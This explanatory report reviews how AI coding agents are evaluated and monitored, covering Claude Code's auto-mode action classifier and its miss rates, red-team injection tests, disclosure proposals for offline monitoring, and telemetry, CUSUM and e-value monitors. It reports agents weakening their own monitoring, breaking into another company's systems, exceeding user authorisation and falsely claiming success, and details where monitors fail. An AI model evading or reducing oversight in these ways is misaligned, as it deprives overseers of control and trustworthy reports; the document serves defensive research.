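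| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much less waiting |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March | 10 April | No problem |
| Instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April | No problem |

Lowering the reasoning effort was a deliberate tradeoff. Internal tests had detected a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind.

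The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once after a session had been idle for an hour, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted the reasoning again at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working but remembered less and less of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw it repeat itself and pick odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. A benchmark would have revealed the bug only if a test session had sat idle for over an hour and then continued. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

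The third change told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. The complaints led Anthropic to run a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models, and the company withdrew the instruction.

As in 2025, the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation, and neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. Anthropic credits the users who sent specific examples with making the fixes possible. This time the faults were in the product built on top of the models, not in the servers, where the 2025 faults had been. People who called the models directly were unaffected, so continuous tests that sent questions straight to the models would have found nothing wrong. The 2026 postmortem does not mention the production evaluations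 promised the year before, which leaves open whether they failed to detect these changes or never covered Claude Code.

Anthropic employees missed the problems in their own use of Claude Code, partly because many of them ran a different version from the public one. Anthropic now plans to have more of them use the exact public build. It will also run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

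Anthropic also reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, the newer model Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which engineers already knew about, and doesn't show how many false warnings the reviewer would raise on sound code.

OpenAI's existing evaluations also missed failures in a model trained for long tasks, but the company found them during limited internal use, before a wide release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on those failures, and added monitoring of whole runs before it restored limited access.

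### A classifier that approves or blocks actions

Evaluations of this kind measure average quality. Claude Code also checks individual actions while the agent is running. In its original default mode, it asks the user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention to what they approve. In auto mode, introduced in 2026, a language-model classifier approves or refuses actions in the user's place.

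The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file. As a result, if the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

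Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows searches, file reading and edits inside the project folder, since users can review those edits later. The classifier handles most of the rest, including shell commands and web requests. It compares each action with more than 20 rules against things like irreversible deletion, sending data outside and switching off logs. Then it considers whether the user authorised the action. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them from a shared server.

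A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decision back to a person.

The classifier works in two stages to save money. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at length, but only about actions the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on three sets of cases.

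| Test set | Cases | Type of error | First stage alone | Both stages | 95% interval for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% | 0.3–0.5% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% | 9–30% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% | 4.4–7.3% |

The intervals come from applying a standard formula (Wilson's) to Anthropic's published rates, taking 17% to mean 9 of the 52 cases, and are not Anthropic's own. They are approximate because 6.6% is not a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged or weighted its results. Even so, they show that the true rate could be about half of 17% or nearly double it.

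The table also shows that when two monitors were chained, the second cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let through about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first had flagged. This may be a good tradeoff for a coding tool, since users who get constant false alarms are likely to switch the monitor off.

Anthropic collected the 52 real cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, just as Wu's first study left out unnoticed failures. If the unnoticed actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the real miss rate is higher than 17%.

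In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change), which does not obviously permit it to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

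### Compared with people, and under attack

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had switched approvals off, but arguably a step back for those who check every action carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people check, with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

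The testers worked in a practice environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers may take more care with their own projects, so their rate could be higher than 13.6%. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its permission requests, which suggests people do scrutinise some decisions.

Auto mode allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. At their overall rate they would have refused about 16, so they were less likely to refuse a command when auto mode had missed it. From these counts, a system that stopped a command whenever either auto mode or a tester objected would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. A more attentive reviewer would presumably catch more of the commands that auto mode missed.

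Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also leaves out any harm the pipeline failed to flag.

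Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen auto mode, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks Anthropic had not seen. On this second set, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the earlier version missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the unseen attacks is more useful because it shows that the improvement extends beyond the examples Anthropic used. Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in real use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

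Another test could show little benefit from the classifier, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it. Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using planted text to try to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic reports that the average success rate against its latest models without auto mode was only 0.09%.

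Auto mode did far worse in an outside stress test that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary. It missed 115 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's request (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. Only 160 of the 253 actions were of a kind that goes to the classifier, and for those the miss rate was still about 70%. Another Claude model judged which actions exceeded the request, and people verified its verdicts, but a slightly different reading of an ambiguous request could change many of them.

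The published miss rates for auto mode range from 5.7% to 81%. They do not necessarily conflict, because each test used different cases and Anthropic changed the classifier between some of the tests. None of the rates shows how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in everyday use.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for several of its subscription plans in August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. It still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

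### What outsiders cannot judge

Anthropic and OpenAI also monitor the agents they use internally for work such as safety research and model training. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, examines the monitoring that happens after an agent has acted. A monitor model reads transcripts and flags suspicious ones for human reviewers, who examine them and decide what to do. The companies test this process with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned agent might take.

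GovAI concludes that outsiders cannot tell from the published results how well Anthropic's or OpenAI's monitoring works. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags the synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard a flagged transcript before anyone reads it. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. That would be weak evidence of good monitoring if employees notice only the obvious cases, and Wu's experience suggests that even an attentive person misses a great deal. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

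GovAI recommends that companies disclose five things:

1. **The share of activity they monitor**, for each type of deployment. A monitor cannot catch anything in a run that it never reads, and an average over all deployments could hide one that has no monitoring.
2. **The share of synthetic attacks that reach human review.** This measures the monitor and the later filters together.
3. **The share of those that the reviewers escalate.** A reviewer who has seen hundreds of false alarms may dismiss a real attack, as Claude Code's testers approved dangerous commands.
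4. **The time from attack to detection.** An alert that comes a month late may concern code that is already in use.
5. **How closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.** GovAI asks companies to make them realistic, because otherwise the second and third figures say little about real attacks.

Suppose a company announces that its monitor flags 90% of synthetic attacks. If the filters pass on 60% of the flagged transcripts, 54% of the attacks reach a person. If reviewers escalate 80% of those, and the company monitors 95% of its agents' activity, about 41% of attacks lead to an escalation (0.95 × 0.54 × 0.80). GovAI's first three disclosures would let an outsider do this calculation with real numbers.

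Realism is the hardest of the five to establish. Auto mode missed 17% of real overeager actions but only 5.7% of synthetic data leaks. The two sets contained different kinds of action, so realism may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who saw only the synthetic result would have expected far fewer misses. The next section covers a controlled study of a telemetry monitor that compares planted and natural failures more directly. Companies have few real cases of deliberate sabotage by an internal agent to compare with, so Apollo's method of inserting attacks into real sessions is a reasonable compromise.

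Whether a person sees a flagged attack depends heavily on the filter that selects transcripts for review. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, calculate from Anthropic's statements that its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people review about 50, or one in 2,000. If nearly all the flags are false alarms, it is right to discard most of them, and a good filter could still send every real attack among them to a reviewer. A filter that chose at random would give each flagged attack a 0.05% chance of being reviewed. These counts don't show where Anthropic's filter lies between these extremes, but GovAI's second disclosure would. Pistillo and colleagues also infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of OpenAI's internal coding runs went on to further review.

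Monitored agents can themselves reduce monitoring coverage. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two agents had done so during ordinary engineering work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that OpenAI plans to require a monitoring safety case, a documented argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of workload.

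When a company publishes figures, outsiders still have to rely on its own measurements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's to a company's systems, staff and documents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is direct evidence that Anthropic's own tests had left gaps, though the exercise covered only some of the monitors and did not produce an overall detection rate.

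In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, and these agents were often unreliable. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues recommend that such assessments run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and that the evaluators keep editorial control so that a company cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

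## A telemetry monitor moved to new models and natural failures

In August 2026, Sunny Dubey released an agent monitor along with its code, its result tables and the recorded runs behind them, so outsiders can examine it in far more detail than any company's internal system. The monitor reads telemetry, the measurements an agent's software emits as it works, such as the length of each output, the tool called and whether the call returned an error. Dubey tested it on planted failures and on a few that arose naturally, and also tried it on models other than the one it had learned from.

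Dubey wanted to make monitoring cheaper, because asking a second language model to judge every step can cost more than running the agent. The telemetry monitor takes about 200 microseconds per step, roughly a thousandth of the time a judge model needs.

The study covers 2,823 runs in 25 datasets, from three agent frameworks. Most of the agents ran on small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1), and some on a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Many of the tasks used mock tools instead of real services. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its models are much weaker than the ones companies now deploy. Its exact rates may not carry over to other systems, but other groups have since encountered several of the same problems.

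### How small surprises add up

The monitor learns only from healthy runs, so nobody has to collect examples of failure first. It works in four steps:

1. A small neural network reads the telemetry of the run so far and predicts the telemetry of the next step.
2. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened. The gap, measured against the gaps that are usual in healthy runs, is the step's surprise score.
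3. It adds the surprises to a running total.
4. It raises an alarm if the total reaches a threshold, which it derives from healthy runs.

The third step uses a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. If $s_t$ is the surprise at step $t$, the running total $W_t$ starts at zero and follows

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + s_t - k)$$

At each step, the monitor subtracts the allowance $k$ from the surprise and adds the result to the total $W_t$. In a healthy run most surprises are smaller than $k$, so the total keeps falling back to zero. The alarm goes off when $W_t$ reaches the threshold $h$.

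Suppose $k$ is 0.5, $h$ is 3, and an agent starts to fail, producing a surprise of 0.8 at every step. Each step adds 0.3 to the total, which reaches 3 at step ten. A monitor that judged each step separately would need a cutoff below 0.8 to catch this failure, and many healthy steps might also exceed that cutoff. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, likewise notes that in factory monitoring, a chart that uses only the current reading works for large, sudden shifts but ignores the recent history that would reveal a small, lasting one.

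A common rule sets $k$ to half the shift one wants to detect quickly, measured in standard deviations. According to the textbook chapter *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ gives a false alarm about once every 465 readings on average. That figure assumes the readings are random and independent, but an agent's steps depend on each other (one long output often leads to another). Setting the threshold from real healthy runs and a chosen false-alarm rate, as Naagarajan and Streif did, is therefore safer.

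CUSUM needs time to detect a failure. If the agent in the example finishes five steps after it starts to go wrong, the total is only 1.5 and no alarm goes off. Dubey found that the monitor's advantage over a detector without memory was more than four times as large when a run continued for at least nine steps after the failure began as when it ended within three.

Dubey's headline result, 71% of failures detected at a 5% false-alarm budget with an AUROC of 0.872, comes from a simulation in which a program wrote the telemetry directly, without a language model. Dubey states that the study bases no claims about real deployments on the simulation. In a direct comparison on runs by a real model, discussed below, the monitor caught 54% of failures and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs.

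### Good ranking with a useless threshold

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks failing runs above healthy ones. If every failing run is paired with every healthy run, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the failing run scores higher. For example, if three failing runs score 9, 6 and 4, and three healthy runs score 7, 3 and 2, the failing run scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

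An alarm threshold of 8 would catch one of these failures without a false alarm. Suppose a change in the agent adds 10 to every score. The runs keep the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.78, but all six runs now exceed the threshold. If the change had halved every score instead, none would exceed it. A monitor can therefore keep its AUROC and still become useless at its old threshold.

AUROC also doesn't account for how rare failures are. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors of agents that follow an attacker's planted instructions. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but at its chosen threshold, with attacks in 2% of runs, only 7.6% of its alarms would be correct.

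### After a change of model

Dubey calibrated the monitor on healthy runs of a Qwen2.5 agent with 7 billion parameters, then used it on a Llama 3.1 agent doing matched tasks. It distinguished failed runs from healthy ones about as well as chance, with an AUROC of 0.527, and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. After Dubey recalibrated it on healthy Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. The failures were therefore detectable from the Llama agent's telemetry, but the original calibration had defined "healthy" using a different model's runs.

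This was worse than the shift in the example above, because the ranking of the runs failed as well as the threshold. One plausible explanation is that ordinary Llama steps already had such high surprise scores that the increase from a failure made little difference.

The monitor also performed at chance when moved to the smaller Qwen2.5 model. That result is harder to interpret, because recalibration raised the AUROC only to 0.556. The smaller model's failures may be hard to tell from its successes using telemetry.

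The monitor's ranking held up better on data from other research groups. Without retraining, it reached an AUROC of 0.779 on the ATBench dataset and 0.745 on the AFTraj-2K dataset. However, at the threshold, the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures in AFTraj-2K, about the same share as flagging one run in 20 at random would catch. AFTraj-2K comes from *AgentForesight* (2026), which trained a language model to audit runs as they unfold. That auditor scored 66 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed failures with false alarms, so the runs contain usable evidence of failure.

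It is unclear why the monitor's ranking still worked on these datasets but not when the monitor was moved between two small models. AUROC depends on the failures in a dataset as well as on the monitor, and long, conspicuous failures are easier to rank. An operator who moves a monitor to a new agent cannot assume that either the ranking or the threshold will still work.

Other monitors have had similar trouble. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) built a CUSUM monitor for agents that operate a desktop computer through screenshots. When they replaced the agent's planning model with a stronger one, the AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.717 and the false-alarm rate tripled. Naagarajan and Streif report that their reference built from successful runs does not transfer to a different agent either.

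A monitor can perform worse even when the agent stays the same. Naagarajan and Streif also tested a detector that reads the text of conversations in which a language model plays the customer. When they replaced only the customer model, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set the threshold of a text-similarity filter so that it flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new harmless tasks with different wording and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of one model's replies and 35.9% of the other's.

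### What recalibration requires

Dubey's monitor must be calibrated on healthy runs from the exact configuration it will monitor, including the same model, tools and temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's outputs are). A change like Anthropic's reduction of Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which shortened waiting times, could alter the telemetry of healthy runs. An operator would then have to recalibrate even though the model's name hadn't changed.

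Dubey treats only 15 healthy runs as the minimum. One false alarm in 15 runs is a rate of 6.7%, so a sample of that size cannot confirm a false-alarm rate of 5%. A threshold with a statistical guarantee requires more data, as the next section explains.

Knowing which runs are healthy is harder. A program can check whether the agent reached its goal in a test environment, but in a live system someone has to inspect the outcomes, just when the new agent is least familiar. If the agent has a common fault that nobody notices, a monitor calibrated on its runs will treat the fault as normal. Some contamination may be tolerable, since Naagarajan and Streif's activation-based detector remained useful when about 30% of its calibration runs were unlabelled failures.

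Abbasi and colleagues tried to avoid labelling. When one of their detectors was moved to a new domain, such as from email to banking, it raised false alarms on 50–72% of harmless runs. They then chose the threshold that reproduced the old alarm rate on 200 unlabelled runs from the new domain. This cut the false alarm rate to 22–31%, which is still high. With the same procedure, a second detector would have caught only 12–27% of attacks if attacks made up 2% of runs. Matching the old alarm rate assumes that the share of bad runs hasn't changed, and an operator who has just replaced the agent has little reason to believe that.

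### Planted failures and natural ones

Dubey injected most of the failures by making the agent loop, breaking its tools, changing its goal, or corrupting the content it received. Because researchers know exactly when an injected failure starts, they can measure how quickly an alarm follows. That measurement doesn't show whether injected failures resemble the ones agents produce by themselves.

Dubey collected 30 runs without any planted fault, at a high temperature of 0.9. Eleven failed. In seven the agent silently stopped early, in three it invented a count, and in one it mixed unsupported material into what it had retrieved. The telemetry monitors caught one of the three invented counts. They separated the natural failures from healthy runs no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.31 and 0.42, and even after calibration at the same temperature they raised false alarms on 36% of healthy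 runs. Dubey says detections at such a false-alarm rate are not evidence that the monitor is fit for use.

An AUROC below 0.5 means that the monitor tended to score healthy runs as more suspicious than failing ones. With 11 failures and at most 19 healthy runs, the standard error is about 0.1, so the true value could still be close to 0.5. But early stopping is a reason to expect a low score. Seven of the 11 failing runs stopped early, which left them fewer steps in which to accumulate surprise. Naagarajan and Streif found that the link between length and failure can reverse from one task to another. Their failing airline agents worked longer before giving up, so transcript length alone gave an AUROC of 0.740. Their failing retail runs were slightly shorter than the successful ones, and the AUROC was 0.456.

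Three invented counts are too few to support a detection rate, because catching one of them is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Dubey planned a replication that required at least 10 fabrications, and fixed the design and analysis before any data came in. Its 55 runs produced only two candidates, so Dubey made no claim from it. These agents rarely invented figures unprompted, which is good for users but leaves the monitor almost untested on one of the failures people worry about most.

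Kumar and colleagues had much more data on natural failures. Their desktop agent attempted 361 tasks and failed 71 of them without any planted fault. In 64 of those failures, it ended by claiming success. Their monitor has the same basic design as Dubey's, with a CUSUM allowance of 0.5 and components fitted on successful runs. Its signals include changes on the screen, the number of tokens the agent writes, and phrases such as "different approach". It caught 42.3% of the failures and raised false alarms on 6.6% of successful runs. With only 71 failures, a standard 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 31% to 54%. Half of the alarms on failing runs came at least 31 steps before the end, early enough for someone to intervene.

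A telemetry monitor can catch natural failures, at least when the agent struggles for a long time. Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught 61% of the failures on tasks that involved several applications, but only 22% on browser tasks and none on media-player or document tasks. In the failures it missed, the agent usually finished quickly, repeated itself little, and confidently but wrongly claimed success. In one document task, the agent misunderstood which style the user wanted but carried out its plan correctly, so its behaviour was no different from that in a successful run.

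Much of the monitor's ability to detect failures also depends on failing runs being long. At a comparable false-alarm rate, an alarm that only counted the agent's tokens caught 34% of failures. The full monitor did modestly better, catching 41% on runs held out from its calibration.

Two other studies directly compared planted failures with natural ones and suggest that planted failures aren't always easier to catch. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) tested a detector of actions that depart from the user's task. The detector caught 72.5% of internally caused departures in synthesised runs and 66.5% in runs that weren't synthesised, a fairly small difference.

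*DataTrace* (2026) measured how often models could identify the root cause of a fault in a data pipeline. GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of real incidents, compared with 11% and 10% for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets, but the sets had no kinds of fault in common. Almost all the real incidents were logic errors that produced no error message. There were only ten real incidents, so the percentages for them are rough. The mismatch in kinds of fault matters more for someone testing a monitor, because it means that an average over planted faults can overestimate or underestimate performance on real ones.

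To estimate how many failures a monitor will catch in use, an operator therefore also needs data from real incidents on how common each kind is.

### When the judge is worse than assumed

Dubey originally intended the telemetry monitor to watch every step and call a judge model, which costs more to run, only when something looked suspicious. In the simulation, Dubey assumed that the judge would detect 90% of failures and raise false alarms 2% of the time. The combination recovered about 82% of the detections that a judge called at every step would have made, with 8% of the calls.

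Dubey later measured a real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on labelled runs:

| | Assumed | Measured | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected | 90% | 54.8% | 44–65% |
| False alarms | 2% | 5.2% | 2–13% |

When Dubey put the measured rates into the simulation and changed nothing else, the saving in calls remained but the recovered detection fell to 43%. Because the monitor feeds into the judge, a weak judge limits the whole system however good the monitor is.

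A current model may do better than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but no judge can recover information that the transcript leaves out. Naagarajan and Streif cite a study by Advani that tested five judges and five ways of prompting them on customer-service runs. No combination exceeded an AUROC of 0.65. A later section covers how well judges agree with people.

The average also combines very different results for different kinds of failure. Gemini caught all 21 cases in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of the cases in which the agent had received corrupted content.

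The telemetry monitors missed different kinds of failure. On four of five datasets from real models, they caught 66–86% of sudden changes of goal. But every monitor that scored the surprise of individual steps missed slow drift, because each step differed little from the one before. A combination of telemetry detectors initially caught 27% of corrupted content. Dubey then added nine features that describe the content of tool results, including whether a retrieved text shared any words with the topic. This raised the detection rate to 58%, and the monitor still caught every failure it had caught before.

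A judge and a telemetry monitor therefore complement each other, but the chain that Dubey simulated loses much of the benefit. A slow drift that does not disturb the telemetry never reaches the judge, even though the judge might recognise it immediately.

### Checks that recompute the answer

Dubey's best results came from much simpler programs. They apply fixed rules and need neither a healthy reference nor a threshold:

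- **Totals.** The program recalculates the total that the agent reported from the tool results that the agent received.
- **Coverage.** It confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires.
- **Tool results.** It tests whether each result has a form that the tool can return.

None of these checks requires the right answer. If an agent receives three prices of $20, $30 and $45 and reports a total of $105, the first check finds the error by adding the prices. If the agent never looked up the third price and reports $50, the total matches the two prices it received, so only the coverage check detects the omission.

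Dubey compared the checks with the telemetry monitor on the same runs. The figures in brackets include the coverage check.

| Runs | Failures caught by checks | False alarms from checks | Failures caught by monitor | False alarms from monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature (0.2) | 60% (96%) | 0 of 63 | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| High temperature (0.9) | 65% (96%) | 0 of 38 | 40% | 6 of 38 |
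| New tasks, checks unchanged | 54% (93%) | 0 of 64 | – | – |

The last row is the fairest test, because Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in the first set of runs. On 120 new runs, the detection rates dropped only slightly. On the same new tasks with a Llama agent, again without adjustment, the checks caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on the ten healthy runs. The same change of model had ruined the telemetry monitor, but these checks rely on addition, which works the same way whichever model the agent uses.

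Although there were no false alarms in 63 runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.6%, which would mean about 4,600 false alarms a day in a system with 100,000 healthy runs a day. The evidence is much stronger for the check on tool results, which raised no alarms in 1,825 healthy runs. By the same calculation, its false-alarm rate is probably below 0.2%.

The checks also caught natural failures that the telemetry monitors had missed. In a set of 30 runs, a five-line program that tests whether the agent completed the task caught all seven that had stopped early and raised no false alarms. When Dubey provoked agents into making up results, the checks caught all 26 fabrications. A separate check, which traces every amount of money in the agent's output back to a tool result, caught only 6 of 11 runs in which an agent had invented an input.

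These rates depend heavily on the tasks. Dubey's agents had to make known tool calls and report a number, so a program could check both. Nobody can write a list of required calls for an open-ended request such as "find out why sales fell", and there may be no total to recalculate. Each new kind of task needs its own rules, and someone has to maintain them as the tools change.

A wrong value that looks normal also goes undetected. If a price database returns $54 instead of $45, the agent adds it up correctly and every check passes. Dubey notes that telemetry cannot reveal such an error either, and that detecting it requires an outside reference, such as a second price source. The monitor also cannot check results that never enter the telemetry.

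The check on tool results is narrow too. It flagged 46% of planted content corruption and 44% of planted loops, but no other type of planted fault. Its alarms were fast, with 215 of 218 coming within one step of the fault. A similar check might have stopped Wu's "platform crisis" at the point where an error message entered the data as if it were news.

### From an alarm to a repair

Dubey also tested how a system can respond to an alarm. For 55 runs with wrong answers, Dubey returned the agent to an earlier point and let it continue under different instructions. Because a second attempt can succeed by luck, a control group received no new information.

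| What the agent received | Wrong runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a second attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| The name of the failed check, without values | 45% |

Only naming the failed check remained statistically significantly better than plain repetition after Dubey corrected for testing five methods. Giving the agent more detail did not help, even though 26 of the 55 detailed messages contained the correct total. Across all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had flagged none of them.

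The group that simply tried again matters for interpreting other repair results, because some failed tasks may succeed when repeated. Kumar and colleagues had a stronger model step in when their alarm went off, and 23 of 70 failed tasks then succeeded. They estimate that repetition alone could account for 13 of those 23.

Retrying also helps only if the agent's tools work. In a smaller test of five kinds of planted failure, retrying fixed only drift from the goal, in four of five runs. An agent with a broken tool gets the same broken result again, so Dubey's system passes such cases on instead of retrying. When an agent was looping, the alarm helped by ending the run after 10 steps instead of 30.

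## Statistical alarms when a monitor's scores shift

Unlike Dubey's telemetry monitor, two other methods have a mathematical limit on false alarms. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts from a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's run, usually by estimating the probability that the run will succeed. It turns these scores into an alarm that goes off in at most a chosen share of successful runs. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the cases a deployed model handles still resemble its calibration data, and whether the model can adapt if they don't.

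E-valuator and WATCH use the same mathematics, but E-valuator assesses one run at a time, while WATCH monitors a stream of cases. E-valuator is a preprint, and WATCH appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Each method tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that nothing is wrong. E-valuator assumes that the run will succeed. WATCH assumes that new cases follow the pattern of the calibration data, apart from changes the model can adjust for.

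An ordinary statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as what was observed if the null hypothesis is true. A monitor that makes one check and raises an alarm when the p-value is below 0.05 has a false-alarm rate of 5%. But a monitor usually checks after every step. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% after twenty.

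Each check on accumulating data reuses the earlier data, so the false-alarm rate rises more slowly than it would if the checks were independent. For a standard two-sided test on normally distributed data, the rate is about 19% after ten equally spaced checks and 25% after twenty. If the checks never stop, a false alarm is eventually certain.

A team could divide the 5% among a planned number of checks, but it can't know in advance whether an agent will take 4 steps or 40, and a tiny allowance for each check makes real failures harder to detect.

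### Betting against the null hypothesis

Both methods replace the p-value with a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis after each new observation. The odds are fair, so if the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's expected wealth after each bet equals the wealth before it. The gambler cannot go into debt. If $M_t$ is the wealth after $t$ observations, Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, states that when the null hypothesis is true

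$$\Pr(M_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } t) \le \alpha$$

For an $\alpha$ of 5%, the threshold is 20. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. If this happened in more than 5% of healthy runs, the gambler's average final wealth would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1, but fair bets cannot turn $1 into more than $1 on average. The argument holds for any number of bets, so a monitor can check after every step, however long the run.

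Suppose a verifier labels each step of a run as good or bad. It labels 20% of steps bad in successful runs and 50% in failing runs, and the steps are independent. A bad step then multiplies the evidence of failure by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a good step multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. These odds are fair because the average factor in a successful run is 0.2 × 2.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 1.

| Step | Verifier's label | Evidence of failure |
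|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1.0 |
| 1 | Bad | 2.5 |
| 2 | Bad | 6.3 |
| 3 | Good | 3.9 |
| 4 | Bad | 9.8 |
| 5 | Bad | 24.4 |

The alarm goes off at step five. In most successful runs, the evidence shrinks towards zero, but in a few it grows by chance, which keeps the average across successful runs at 1. A failing run takes about 15 steps on average to reach the alarm threshold of 20, and no run can reach it in fewer than four steps. Like CUSUM, the method therefore misses failures in short runs.

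### E-valuator

The evidence in the example is a ratio of probabilities. If $S_1, \dots, S_t$ are the verifier's scores so far, then

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{success}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}$$

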